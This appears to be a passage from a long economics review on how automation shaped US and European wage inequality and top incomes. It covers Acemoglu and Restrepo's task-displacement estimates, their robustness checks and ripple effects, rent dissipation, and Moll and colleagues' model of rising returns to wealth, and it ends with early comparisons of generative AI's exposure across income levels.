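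Acemoglu and Restrepo addressed the same problem at the level of workers. If higher markups lowered everybody's pay in an industry, the losses would depend on which industry people worked in, not on whether their jobs were routine. One set of regressions therefore controls separately for a group's exposure to industries with falling labour shares and for its general tendency to do routine work. The estimated effect of displacement then reflects only the additional loss from doing routine work in an industry where the labour share fell. The estimates generally remain large, though less precise.

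The controls for markups and unions also allowed for the possibility that routine workers suffered most. A union's decline, for example, could hurt assembly workers more than engineers at the same company. Displacement still predicted lower pay after these controls, as it did after controls for Chinese imports.

The results are more sensitive to the assumption about how easily capital replaces labour in tasks that machines already perform. The main version sets this elasticity of substitution to one. If it is above one, cheaper capital lowers the labour share even without new automation, so part of the fall no longer counts as displacement. At an elasticity of 1.2, the estimate with the fullest controls shrinks to −0.73 (standard error 0.54), which is not clearly different from zero. At 0.8, it is −2.05 and clearly negative. Most studies put the elasticity below one, which favours Acemoglu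 and Restrepo's conclusion. But if Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25 is right, the evidence is much weaker once all the controls are included.

### The same method in Europe

*Automation and Income Inequality in Europe* (Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues, 2023) avoids the ambiguity of the labour share by leaving it out of the formula. It compares 30 groups in each of 14 European countries, 420 in all, between 2006 and 2018. It keeps the weights for each group's industries and routine jobs but replaces the fall in the labour share with the increase in robots per worker, adjusted for the industry's growth. As in the study of US commuting zones, it predicts exposure from the spread of robots in five other European countries.

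In the European study, the groups most exposed to robots fell behind in both pay and employment, with the larger effect on pay. Average pay in the sample rose by 26 log points over the period, so a group could fall behind without becoming poorer. The finding supports the American result because weaker unions or higher markups cannot affect the European measure of displacement by lowering the labour share, although they could still have hurt the same workers. It does not confirm the size of the American estimate, because the European study covers only robots and a later, shorter period, and leaves out southern Europe, which had a severe recession.

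Doorley and colleagues also simulated what each household's income would have been if robots had stayed at their 2006 level, accounting for changes in taxes and benefits. In most countries, robots accounted for less than 1 percent of the Gini coefficient of household income in 2018, and benefits offset most of the losses. Automation can therefore widen pay gaps between groups of workers while barely changing total income inequality, at least in countries with generous welfare systems.

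### How much the estimates vary

The American study's main findings hold under many changes in method, but their size varies. All versions in the table use observed labour-share declines and control for sex, education, manufacturing work and the growth or decline of each group's industries.

| Version | β | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| US-born workers only | −1.48 | 64% |
| Men only | −0.83 | 46% |
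| Women only | −2.66 | 90% |
| Jobs suited to robots instead of routine jobs | −0.85 | 49% |
| Jobs suited to software instead of routine jobs | −1.46 | 56% |
| Labour's share of sales instead of value added | −0.91 | 43% |
| Without commodity-producing industries | −1.39 | 52% |
| 1980–2000 | −1.36 | 27% |
| 2000–2016 | −1.22 | 55% |

In every version, groups with more displacement fell behind. Restrepo concludes in his review of the field that there is "wide qualitative support" for displacement effects. The estimates differ in size, though, and the largest in the table is about three times the smallest.

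The difference between men and women is the hardest to explain. Without controls, the two estimates are almost the same, at −1.52 and −1.57. With controls, the women's estimate is three times the men's, and with the stricter measure of displacement the women's estimate is −3.86. In the simple task model, β depends on how easily firms substitute one task for another, which should not differ this much between male and female workers. Ripple effects might explain some of the difference if women and men compete for different jobs. The women's estimate might also include the effects of other changes in their working lives between 1980 and 2016, when many more of them entered professional jobs.

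The percentage explained also needs some care. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate it as

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\beta\;\mathrm{Cov}(d_g,\,\Delta \ln w_g)}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta \ln w_g)}$$

This is the variation in pay growth associated with displacement, given the estimated β. The figure can exceed 100 percent when the equation includes other variables, because some of them push in the opposite direction. For women, it reaches 130 percent in the version with the strictest measure and the fullest controls. "50 to 70 percent" therefore summarizes the main estimates and does not mean that only 30 to 50 percent is left for all other causes.

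The study also contains less independent evidence than a sample of 500 groups normally would, because all the groups' displacement figures come from the same 49 changes in labour share. If one large industry's labour share fell for a reason unrelated to automation, the displacement figures for dozens of groups would be wrong in the same direction. Leaving out commodity producers, whose labour shares move with world prices, makes little difference to the result. But the standard errors in the supplement treat the groups as independent. They do not allow for unexplained changes in pay that groups share because they work in the same industries, so the true margins of error are probably wider.

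The dates do not match perfectly either, because the pay data start in 1980 and the labour-share data in 1987. The study therefore has to assume that the industries that automated most after 1987 also automated most in the early 1980s, when the college premium was rising fastest. This may be why displacement explains less of the variation before 2000 than after. The result for the two periods also depends on letting the controls have different effects in each period. If their effects must be the same in both, β shrinks to −0.94, and to −0.61 with the fullest set of controls, where displacement explains only 21 percent of the variation.

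Acemoglu and Restrepo also used regional data to compare members of the same group in different parts of the country. They tested, for example, whether men with a high school education lost more where local industries had automated more. The estimated effects shrink when the comparison includes a fixed effect for each group, which removes everything that happened to that group nationwide. Some of the national estimate may therefore reflect other things that happened to these groups. But the fixed effects also remove part of automation's real effect, because workers can move and firms in different regions compete, which can spread the effect across the country.

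### Policy and the timing of the pay gap

The most displaced groups began to fall behind around 1980, so critics have pointed to other changes at that time. ITIF (2021), a think tank that promotes technology and opposes taxes on robots, notes that pay began to diverge by education in 1981, at the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency. It attributes the divergence to weaker unions, more low-skilled immigration and a lower minimum wage.

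The 2022 study contains partial answers to all three. The estimate for US-born workers is about as large as the one for everybody, so low pay among immigrants did not produce the result, though immigrants might still have competed with US-born workers for the same jobs. A falling minimum wage should have hurt workers in low-paid jobs whether or not those jobs were routine. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated low-paid from routine jobs, β stayed between about −1.5 and −1.9, and workers in low-paid jobs did no worse in industries with larger labour-share declines. The answer on unions is the least complete. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for the fall in union membership, but a regression cannot fully separate its effect from automation's when many routine factory workers lost both their union and their tasks, sometimes because an employer could threaten to replace them with machines.

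The Economic Policy Institute, whose criticism of the robot research appears above, makes a broader case in *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, which compares two pay gaps. Between 1979 and 2000, the college premium grew by 1.00 percentage point a year, and the gap between pay at the 95th percentile and the median grew by 0.76 log points a year. From 2000 to 2019, growth in the college premium slowed to 0.13 percentage points a year, while growth in the gap between the top and the middle rose to 1.00 log points a year. Demand for graduates grew 46 percent more slowly after 1999 than in the two decades before. Mishel (2022), in *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression*, concludes that there is no basis for treating automation as a significant cause of wage inequality since the mid-1990s.

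These figures are strong evidence against an explanation that works through the college premium, but weaker evidence against task displacement, which can also widen gaps among people without degrees. In the 2022 study, displacement explains more of the variation between groups after 2000 than before. But those results use observed labour-share declines, which after 2000 may include the effects of growing market power, and the institute's own measures of investment show a slowdown.

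### Inequality within groups

The institute's most important objection concerns pay gaps among people with the same level of education, which it estimates account for about 60 percent of the rise in wage inequality. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare the average pay of groups, so they leave out any widening of pay gaps within each group. They group workers by age, sex, race and immigration status as well as education, so they miss somewhat less than 60 percent of the increase, but probably still a large part of it.

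The headline figure covers only pay differences between groups. If 40 percent of the rise in inequality was between groups, and displacement explained 50 to 70 percent of that, displacement would account for 20 to 28 percent of the total rise. This is a rough guide, because explaining differences in pay growth is not quite the same as explaining a rise in inequality.

This omission matters most for the highest earners. A chief executive and a schoolteacher with the same degree, age and background belong to the same group, and the study averages their pay. Both probably lost few tasks to automation, so displacement does little to explain why executives' pay rose so much faster. The method can therefore explain almost none of the rise in the top 1 percent's share of pay. It is much better suited to explaining the pay gap between graduates and the machine operators and clerks whose routine work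 machines took over.

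## Real wages, competition between workers and lost pay premiums (2022–2026)

The comparison of 500 groups shows which groups fell behind others, but not whether any became poorer. A gap of 20 log points in pay growth between two groups could mean that real pay rose by 5 points in one and 25 in the other, or that it fell by 15 in one and rose by 5 in the other. Census data record average pay growth, but that average reflects everything that happened to the US economy over 36 years, and a regression across groups cannot isolate automation's contribution to it.

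Displaced workers may also compete for other workers' jobs and lower those workers' pay, which would make the less displaced groups a poor basis for comparison. The same 2022 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimates real wages with a full model that adds productivity gains, shifts of spending between industries, and the ripple effects of this competition.

### Productivity gains and shifts between industries

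The productivity gain depends on how much firms save when a machine takes over a task, and nobody has measured these savings for the whole economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo apply the 30 percent saving from their robot research to software and other machinery too.

Automation also makes some industries' products cheaper. Customers then buy more of them, but usually not enough to keep spending constant. Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between industries' products, which means that a 10 percent fall in an industry's relative price raises the relative quantity sold by only 2 percent. Spending shifts to other industries, and workers in the automating industry can lose out even if machines took none of their tasks. But in the supplement to their 2022 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that industry shifts alone account for only about 6 percent of the differences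 in pay growth between groups.

### When clerks compete for shop jobs

Ripple effects matter much more. In the earlier numerical example, machines took over 10 percent of the tasks of a group that earned 20 percent of output. Here that group is clerks, shop workers also earn 20 percent of output, all other workers earn 25 percent and capital earns 35 percent. If workers can't switch tasks, clerks' pay falls by 6 percent and everyone else's rises by 4 percent.

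Now suppose that clerks can do some of the shop workers' tasks, such as taking orders and checking stock. For every 1 percent that clerks' pay falls relative to shop workers' pay, shops reassign enough work to raise the clerks' task share by 0.75 percent and lower the shop workers' by 0.75 percent. Wages settle once clerks' pay has fallen by 4 percent relative to shop workers' pay, at which point clerks have regained 3 percent of their tasks and shop workers have lost 3 percent of theirs. Clerks' pay falls by 3 percent instead of 6, shop workers' pay rises by 1 percent instead of 4, and all other workers still gain 4 percent.

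The propagation matrix puts this competition into numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta \ln w_{\text{clerks}}\\ \Delta \ln w_{\text{shops}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.04-0.10\\ 0.04-0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.03\\ 0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

The column on the right holds each group's gain from output growth minus its own displacement. The top row of the matrix gives clerks 70 percent of their own shock and 30 percent of the shop workers', and the bottom row does the reverse. With more groups, the matrix also includes later rounds of competition, for example when shop workers who have lost tasks start competing with warehouse staff. In general it is

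$$\Theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{\partial \ln \Gamma}{\partial \ln w}\right)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix and the derivative measures how each group's task share responds to every group's wage.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that no entry in this matrix is negative, so competition never turns one group's displacement into a gain for another. They also prove that displacement lowers the wage of the group that lost the tasks at least as much as it lowers any competitor's wage, and that large groups affect small competitors more than small groups affect large ones.

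Competition between workers does not change productivity or the average wage in this model. It narrows the gap between clerks and shop workers from 10 points to 4, but puts shop workers 3 points behind unaffected workers. If shop workers were already badly paid, part of the clerks' loss has moved to the bottom of the pay scale. A researcher who compared only clerks with shop workers would find a loss of 4 points, although clerks have fallen 7 points behind unaffected workers.

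With 500 groups, the matrix has 250,000 entries, too many to estimate from 500 wage changes, so Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that groups compete more if they worked in similar occupations or industries, or had similar ages and education. In their main estimate, a group that loses 10 percent of its tasks loses about 9 percent of its pay, before any gain from productivity. Without competition, it would lose 20 percent. If every other group also lost 10 percent of its tasks, competition would lower the average group's pay by about another 11 percent, mostly because of workers from similar occupations.

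### Real pay since 1980

With all three additions, automation explains about half of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016, and 80 percent of the rise in the college premium. It lowers the real pay of men without a high school degree by 8.8 percent and that of women without one by 2.3 percent. It raises productivity by only 3.4 percent over the 36 years, or less than 0.1 percent a year.

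The supplement shows how much these results depend on the assumptions. Its baseline counts only the falls in labour share predicted from robots, machinery and software, so its figures differ slightly from the ones above.

| Version | Differences in pay growth explained | Men without high school | Women without high school | Average pay | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (λ = 0.5, cost saving 30%) | 47% | −8.4% | −3.4% | +5.2% | +3.4% |
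| λ = 0.3 | 44% | −7.7% | −3.5% | +5.2% | +3.4% |
| λ = 0.7 | 50% | −9.2% | −3.2% | +5.2% | +3.4% |
| Cost saving 50% | 45% | −4.8% | −0.5% | +8.6% | +5.7% |
| Capital–labour elasticity 0.8 | 39% | −5.6% | −4.8% | +5.9% | +3.9% |
| Capital–labour elasticity 1.2 | 54% | −11.1% | −1.4% | +4.5% | +3.0% |

The size of the cost saving hardly affects relative pay but greatly affects real pay. A saving of 50 percent would nearly halve the men's loss in real pay and almost eliminate the women's. The figures for real pay are therefore much less certain than the finding that these groups fell behind.

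The results barely change with λ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the ripple effects from the same wage changes that the model is meant to explain. Without ripple effects, the model would explain 143 percent of the differences in pay growth at a λ of 0.3 and 70 percent at 0.7. The estimated ripple effects adjust to bring both figures down to about half.

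Competition also moved part of the loss from men to women. In the baseline, without ripple effects, pay falls by 15.1 percent for men without a high school degree and by 2.8 percent for women without one. With ripple effects included, it falls by 8.4 percent for these men and 3.4 percent for these women.

In the same calculation, automation lowers the labour share by 10.4 percentage points. By Elsby and colleagues' measures, the share fell by only about four to six points up to 2010–12. Either new tasks and other forces offset part of automation's effect, or the model overstates that effect.

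### Why firms automate well-paid jobs

The 2022 model assumes that workers with the same skills earn the same in every job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, drop this assumption. Some jobs pay workers more than they could earn in comparable jobs, because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's policy of paying well to motivate staff. Economists call this extra pay a worker rent. The term excludes higher pay for dangerous work or scarce skills.

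Suppose a welder earns 27 dollars an hour and could earn 20 elsewhere, a premium of 7 dollars, or 35 percent. A robot that does an hour of the same work for 24 dollars saves the firm 3 dollars. The welder moves to a 20-dollar job and produces about 20 dollars' worth of output an hour. The economy loses 4 dollars, because the robot costs 24 dollars and frees labour worth only 20. If the welder had earned 20 dollars to begin with, the firm would not have bought the robot. A robot that cost 18 dollars would save the firm 9 dollars but benefit the economy by only 2.

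Other things being equal, firms therefore gain most by automating the jobs that pay a premium. Acemoglu makes the point about managers in the MIT News article *Study* (Dizikes, 2026): "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

Leaving out ripple effects, a group's average pay changes by

$$\Delta \ln \bar{w}_g = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\Delta \ln y - d_g\right) - \rho\, d_g$$

where ρ is the proportion by which rents in the automated jobs exceed the group's average. At a ρ of 35 percent, a group that loses 10 percent of its tasks loses an extra 3.5 percent of its pay. Ripple effects don't spread this part of the loss, because a former welder competes for other work at the ordinary wage, whatever the old job paid.

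Productivity changes by

$$\Delta \ln TFP = \sum_g s_g\, d_g\left[(1+\rho)\,\pi_g - \rho\right]$$

With a cost saving of 30 percent and a ρ of 35 percent, the bracket is 0.405 minus 0.35, so lost premiums cancel 86 percent of the gain. At this ρ, automation that saves less than about 26 percent lowers productivity. Firms may therefore profit from so-so automation even when it makes the economy less productive.

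### Evidence of lost premiums

If automation removes the better-paid jobs within a group, pay within that group should become more equal. Workers at the bottom have no premium to lose, so their pay changes only with the group's basic wage. Workers higher up also lose their premium. Those at the very top may avoid this extra loss, because machines can't yet do some of the best-paid jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found this U-shaped pattern in the same 500 groups, using the 1980 census and surveys from 2015 to 2017. Relative pay fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of a group's pay range for each 10 points of displacement, and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. The loss at the 99th percentile was about the same as at the bottom.

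They took pay at each group's 30th percentile as the basic wage and counted larger losses above it as lost premiums. They also checked whether displaced groups had moved out of jobs that appeared to pay a premium. The methods give rather different answers:

| How they measured the premium | Estimated premium in automated jobs |
|---|---|
| Extra losses above the 30th percentile | 37% |
| The same, adjusted for job quality | 28% |
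| Pay differences between industries and occupations in 1980 | 39% |
| Pay that laid-off workers lost in their next job | 20% |
| How rarely workers left for another employer | 28% |
| How rarely workers quit into unemployment | 45% |

The lost jobs may have paid more because they were unpleasant, in which case replacing people in them need not waste anything. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for working conditions using a 1977 survey, which reduced the estimates only slightly. The adjustment is crude because it gives each industry one score, which misses differences between, say, a foundry's furnace workers and its clerks. The evidence on quitting is stronger, since workers should have no special reason to keep a job whose higher pay only makes up for bad conditions.

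Higher pay might also reflect greater skill. Comparing the same person's pay before and after a layoff deals with this and gives the lowest estimate in the table. Even that estimate may be too high, because some of the lost pay could be for skills useful only to the old employer. Minimum wages are a less serious problem, because the U-shape remains among groups whose average pay in 1980 was well above the minimum.

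The model also treats premiums as fixed. If the welder could keep the job by accepting 23 dollars, the firm would have no reason to buy the 24-dollar robot, and nothing would be wasted. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that displaced groups did move out of high-premium jobs, by about as much as their pay losses imply. The match is loose, with estimates from 20 to 45 percent, but it shows that pay cuts did not save all of these jobs.

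### How much lost premiums add

In the October 2025 revision, automation explains 52 percent of the rise in pay inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016, with lost premiums accounting for 10 of those 52 points. An earlier presentation, *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2023), put the total at 60 percent, with 16 percent due to lost premiums. Dizikes describes the 52 percent as a share of the growth in income inequality, which is too broad because the estimate excludes pay gaps within groups and all income from wealth.

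Lost premiums have a larger effect on real pay. If they are excluded, automation lowers the pay of men without a college degree by 2.4 percent and raises that of women without one by 2.4 percent. Including them, the men's pay falls by 8 percent and the women's by 2.2 percent, and the average worker's gain shrinks from about 4.5 percent to 0.5 percent. Over the same period, the actual pay of men without a degree fell by 6.5 percent.

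The productivity gain falls from 3 percent to 0.3 percent. According to the paper's summary, lost premiums offset 60 to 90 percent of the gain. The lower figure assumes a premium of 20 percent and the higher one 35 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo also try a premium of 50 percent, at which automation lowers productivity by nearly 0.5 percent and average pay by 0.7 percent. The assumed cost saving matters just as much, so the size of the waste is less well established than its existence. In the simple formula above, raising the cost saving from 30 to 50 percent while keeping the premium at 35 percent reduces the wasted share of the gain from 86 to 52 percent.

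These results also bear on the dispute over whether automation or weaker unions explain inequality. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that labour shares fell further in industries with higher pay premiums. If a union contract raises pay and the employer responds by buying robots, bargaining power and automation both contribute to the loss.

Pay gaps narrowed within displaced groups, which makes total pay inequality harder to explain. This narrowing fits the record of workers without degrees, whose pay gaps within groups stopped widening in the 1990s and then shrank. But these gaps kept growing among graduates, so the widening within groups that the Economic Policy Institute emphasises must come mostly from something other than displacement by automation.

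### Why the middle lost most

Automation has mostly affected workers in the middle of the pay scale. The usual explanation is that they did most of the routine tasks. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) adds that automating a job saves more money when the job pays well, so low pay can protect a job from automation.

Suppose a machine could do a cleaner's or a clerk's work for 15 dollars an hour, but not a manager's. If cleaners earn 12 dollars and clerks earn 20, firms automate only the clerk's job. Displaced clerks then compete for tasks just above and just below their old ones. In the model, the workers closest to the automated tasks lose most, so pay gaps widen in the upper half of the pay scale and narrow in the lower half, a pattern called wage polarisation.

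Cleaners lose this protection if the machine's cost drops to 11 dollars. Firms then automate their jobs too, and the lowest-paid workers lose the most, instead of those in the middle. A minimum wage above 15 dollars could also lead firms to automate cleaning, though it raises the pay of cleaners who keep their jobs. When Acemoglu and Loebbing simulate a 16-dollar minimum wage for the United States, pay becomes considerably more equal, but employment, output and pay at the top all fall.

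The model was fitted to the 1980 wage distribution and the estimated effects of automation up to 2016. Another fall in the cost of capital as large as the one in that period would increase inequality more, because it would affect more low-paid work. Real wages need not fall as much, since the productivity gains grow as machines get cheaper, provided that firms can keep buying them at a constant cost.

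Acemoglu and Loebbing also simulate AI as a technology that improves machines only at tasks people still do. Inequality rises even more than it does with cheaper capital, because this AI displaces workers without making machines more productive at the tasks they already do. Low-skilled workers lose the most, and highly skilled workers gain. The result depends on the assumption that people keep the most complex tasks, so it offers little evidence about an AI that takes over professional work first.

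## How automation raises income from wealth (2022)

The real wage estimates above assume that firms can buy as many machines as they want at a constant cost, so the whole productivity gain eventually goes to workers. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) drops this assumption. In its version of the task model, households supply more capital only if they earn a higher return. Automation increases firms' demand for capital, so the return rises permanently and part of the gain goes to owners of capital instead of workers.

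### Why the return rises

Standard growth models treat all households as one family that lives forever. If the return on saving is higher than this family requires to postpone spending, it keeps saving until the extra capital pushes the return back down. A new technology can therefore raise the return only temporarily.

Real fortunes are less durable, because owners die, heirs spend the money and businesses fail. Moll and colleagues represent all of this with a single event, a "dissipation shock", which has the same chance of striking every household each year and leaves it with nothing but its pay. Households must constantly rebuild the lost capital out of their earnings, and they do so only if the return exceeds the rate at which they discount the future. The more production depends on capital, the more they have to rebuild and the higher the return must be:

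$$r - \rho = p\,\sigma\,\alpha_{net}$$

Here r is the return on wealth, and ρ is the discount rate, the return at which households would neither build up nor run down their wealth. The term p is the yearly probability of losing everything. The term σ measures how reluctant households are to postpone spending. When σ is 2, an extra percentage point of return makes their spending grow only half a point faster each year. The term $\alpha_{net}$ is capital's share of income after depreciation.

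With p at 4.5 percent, σ at 2 and a net capital share of 20 percent, the gap between the return and the discount rate is 0.045 × 2 × 0.20 = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. If automation raises the net capital share to 25 percent, the gap widens to 2.25 points.

The formula comes from setting saving equal to losses. Suppose a household counts as wealth both its assets and the present value of its future pay. This broad wealth grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/σ until a shock strikes. For the economy as a whole, with assets K and yearly pay w, the capital stock is stable when

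$$\frac{r-\rho}{\sigma}\left(K+\frac{w}{r}\right) = p\,K$$

Rearranging this gives the formula above, because assets are the same fraction of broad wealth as capital income is of net income. In the example, broad wealth grows by 0.9 percent a year. Assets are a fifth of broad wealth, so this growth equals 4.5 percent of assets and exactly replaces the share that disappears each year.

### Less of the gain for workers

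A productivity gain has to go either to workers or to owners of capital:

$$\Delta \ln TFP = (1-s_K)\,\Delta \ln \bar{w} + s_K\,\Delta \ln R$$

In a simulation by Moll and colleagues, automation raises productivity by 2.5 percent, and the gross capital share, $s_K$, starts at 34.5 percent. The effect on average pay depends on R, the yearly cost of using capital, which is the return plus depreciation. If R stayed constant, average pay would rise by about 3.8 percent. If R rose by a tenth, from 11.5 to about 12.7 cents a year per dollar of capital, capital owners would receive more than the entire gain and average pay would fall by about 1.5 percent. In the full simulation, the return rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent and average pay ends up about 1 percent lower.

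The higher return also helps answer an objection about investment. If automation raised the capital share from 34.5 to 43 percent and the cost of capital did not change, the ratio of capital to output would have had to grow by about 25 percent. If the return on capital also rose, the ratio would have had to grow by only about 15 percent, which Moll and colleagues consider well within the range of the US data.

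All of this depends on how much the supply of capital grows when its return rises. At a p of 4.5 percent, one more percentage point of return eventually raises the supply of capital by about 50 log points, or 65 percent. Moll and colleagues call this a conservative choice, because much of the evidence suggests a weaker response.

In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), however, automation raises productivity so much that households save more and the return on investment falls. The capital stock is 63 percent larger than it would be without automation, consumption is 18 percent higher and total wages grow. Low-skilled households with little wealth still consume less.

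### Why top incomes pull away

A higher return adds most to the wealth of families that go longest without a shock. If the yearly chance of a shock, p, is 4.5 percent, about one family in ten goes 51 years without one, and one in a hundred goes 102 years. With a gap of 1.8 points, a family's broad wealth grows to 1.6 times its starting level after 51 years without a shock and 2.5 times after 102. With a gap of 2.25 points, it grows to 1.8 and 3.2 times, so the richer family's lead widens.

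This process produces a Pareto distribution, in which each tenfold step up in rarity, such as from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, multiplies income by 10 raised to the power of the tail index. A higher index therefore means that more income is concentrated among the very richest. In the simple model, the tail index equals the net capital share and rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

Actual US incomes are much more concentrated than the model predicts. Moll and colleagues put the tail index at 0.54 in 1980. To account for this concentration, they extended the model to include risk. In the extended version, 6.6 percent of households can invest in risky businesses, partly with money borrowed from everyone else, who can hold only safe bonds. An investor who has several good years in a row can get rich much faster than by saving steadily.

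They then assumed that automation of routine jobs caused the whole rise in the gross capital share between 1980 and 2014, from 34.5 to 42.8 percent. On that assumption, the tail index rises from 0.54 to 0.65, which means the income needed to enter the top 0.1 percent rises from about 3.5 to about 4.5 times the income needed to enter the top 1 percent. Higher returns raise the index to 0.63, and the rest of the increase comes from investors holding more risky capital.

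Moll and colleagues put this at about 75 percent of the measured US increase in the tail index, and at roughly 70 percent in a later passage. Either figure is an upper limit on automation's role if higher markups or other causes also lowered the labour share. If automation caused only half of the fall, its contribution would be roughly half as large. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that higher markups or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on top incomes if either raised owners' after-tax share by the same amount.

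The calculation also compares two long-run states, and fortunes in the model take far longer to build up than they did in the United States after 1980. The 75 percent is therefore automation's eventual effect, much of which would not have appeared by 2014. Moll and colleagues suggest that the model would adjust faster if some people consistently earned higher returns than others, as they do in reality.

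### The composition effect

According to the older argument, a higher capital share makes total income more unequal because ownership is concentrated, even if returns stay the same. Moll and colleagues call this a composition effect and find it small. In 1980, the top 1 percent received 15.3 percent of capital income and 8.3 percent of labour income. Moving one percentage point of national income from labour to capital would have raised their share of total income by 0.07 points, and moving six points would have raised it by about 0.4. Their actual share rose from 10 to 20 percent between 1980 and 2012.

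However, the composition effect grows as ownership becomes more concentrated. On the Treasury figures given earlier, a one-point shift would now raise the top 0.1% of families' share of total income by almost 0.3 points, so an effect that was minor in 1980 could matter considerably in future.

### Falling interest rates

By three different measures, the return on US business capital rose by one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020, which fits the claim that automation raises the return on wealth. The fall in interest rates seems to conflict with that claim, since the long-run safe rate in the United States dropped by about three points between 1960 and 2020. Moll and colleagues reply that safe bonds are a poor guide to what rich people earn.

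Low interest rates can even help the rich, because many of them borrow, either directly or through the businesses they own. For example, an investor might own $1.30 of business capital for every dollar of personal wealth by borrowing the other 30 cents. If the capital earns 6.5 percent and the loan costs 3 percent, the investor earns 7.55 percent on personal wealth. If the interest rate falls to 1 percent, that return rises to 8.15 percent.

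Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. In a growing economy, top inequality depends on how far this return exceeds the discount rate plus σ times the growth rate. That gap widened by 1.5 to 3.5 points, partly because economic growth slowed, which automation does not cause in their model.

The difference between risky and safe returns may have several other causes. Farhi and Gourio (2018), in *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends*, also found that the return on private capital had held steady or risen while safe rates fell. They attribute this to growing market power, intangible assets missing from the statistics, and investors demanding more compensation for risk.

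In *The Return on Capital in Disaggregated Economies*, Chiavari, Faltermeier and Goraya (2024) find that the return on capital, after subtracting profits, fell from about 9 percent in 1982 to 6 percent, which is still above the safe rate. This weakens the case that automation made top fortunes grow faster, since automation should raise the return on capital itself. Top fortunes could still have grown faster, because the rich own the firms and receive the profits too.

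Falling rates could also have widened wealth gaps directly. In *Wealth Inequality in a Low Rate Environment* (2024), Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant argue that lower rates made it cheaper for entrepreneurs to raise money. A founder who needs $10 million has to sell a fifth of a company worth $50 million, but only a tenth if low rates have raised its value to $100 million. Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant estimate that falling required returns explain roughly 40 percent of the rise in top wealth inequality between 1985 and 2015. In *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality with Declining Interest Rates* (2023), Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues find that lower rates raised the value of some households' portfolios much more than others', and that this difference could explain the entire rise in financial wealth inequality since the 1980s.

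These percentages can't be added to the 75 percent, which refers to income. A stock that doubles in price while paying the same dividend makes its owner wealthier without raising the income from it. Moll and colleagues leave changing asset prices out of their model, so the model is a better guide to top incomes than to the rise in measured wealth.

### Pay and total income

In this model, higher returns reduce every group's pay by the same proportion, compared with an economy where capital is unlimited, so they do not make pay more unequal. Relative pay depends only on whose tasks machines take over. In the calibration, real pay falls by 10 percent at the 25th percentile and rises by 7 percent at the 95th. Task displacement creates that gap, and the higher return explains why average pay hardly grows.

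The results for total income are quite different at the top, where incomes rise by about 20 percent just inside the top 1 percent and by 55 percent for the top 0.1 percent. Incomes fall by 5 to 10 percent in the bottom half of the distribution and barely change between the 50th and 80th percentiles. Almost all of the gain at the very top comes from capital. Pay adds little to that gain or even reduces it, because more of the people who reach the top are investors with modest wages.

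In US data, pay matters more at the top than in the model. Capital accounts for 30 to 70 percent of income growth at the very top, depending on the data and on how researchers classify the profits of owner-managed businesses. The higher return therefore helps explain the growth of the highest incomes, about which the comparison of 500 groups could explain little, but it does not explain why top salaries rose so much.

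Automation can also affect wealth through the risk of losing a job. Gomes, Jansson and Karabulut (2024) found in *Do Robots Increase Wealth Dispersion?* that households more exposed to automation at work accumulated less wealth, partly because they moved their savings out of shares. These households gave up returns of as much as 4.3 percent a year, according to London Business School's summary of the study, *Do robots increase wealth dispersion*. Workers whose pay was most at risk were therefore less likely to benefit from a higher return on capital.

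High earners are increasingly likely to own a lot of capital too. In *Homoploutia*, Berman and Milanovic (2023) found that only 10 percent of Americans in the top tenth by capital income were also in the top tenth by labour income in 1950, compared with 30 percent now. They attribute a fifth of the rise in income inequality since 1986 to this growing overlap. In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) apply the model to AI in the United Kingdom and find that high earners there also hold the most wealth.

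This overlap matters if machines start to take over well-paid work. Suppose a manager earns 200,000 dollars a year and owns a million dollars in shares. If automation cuts the manager's pay by 5 percent and raises the return on shares by one percentage point, the manager loses 10,000 dollars in salary and gains 10,000 dollars from the shares. If a cleaner owns no shares and earns the same wage as before, the pay gap between the two shrinks, but the gap in their total income stays the same.

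## First comparisons of AI with earlier automation (2023–2025)

The first studies of generative AI pointed to a different pattern from that of automation after 1980. AI seemed best suited to tasks in well-paid jobs, and in early experiments it helped the weakest performers most. Either finding could mean more equal pay, even if capital's share of income kept rising.

### Exposure rises with pay

Rockall and colleagues compared AI with earlier automation using a survey of 28,588 British employees from 2016 to 2020. They measured exposure to AI with an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which compares what AI applications can do with the abilities each occupation requires. They counted the highest-ranking occupations, up to 30 percent of hours worked, as exposed. For earlier automation, they applied the same cut-off to an index of routine work, so the two technologies affect the same amount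 of work and only the workers affected differ.

About 15 percent of workers at the 10th percentile of income were in occupations exposed to AI, compared with about 60 percent at the 90th. By contrast, nearly half of the workers with the lowest incomes were exposed to the earlier automation of routine work, but fewer than a fifth of those with high incomes were.

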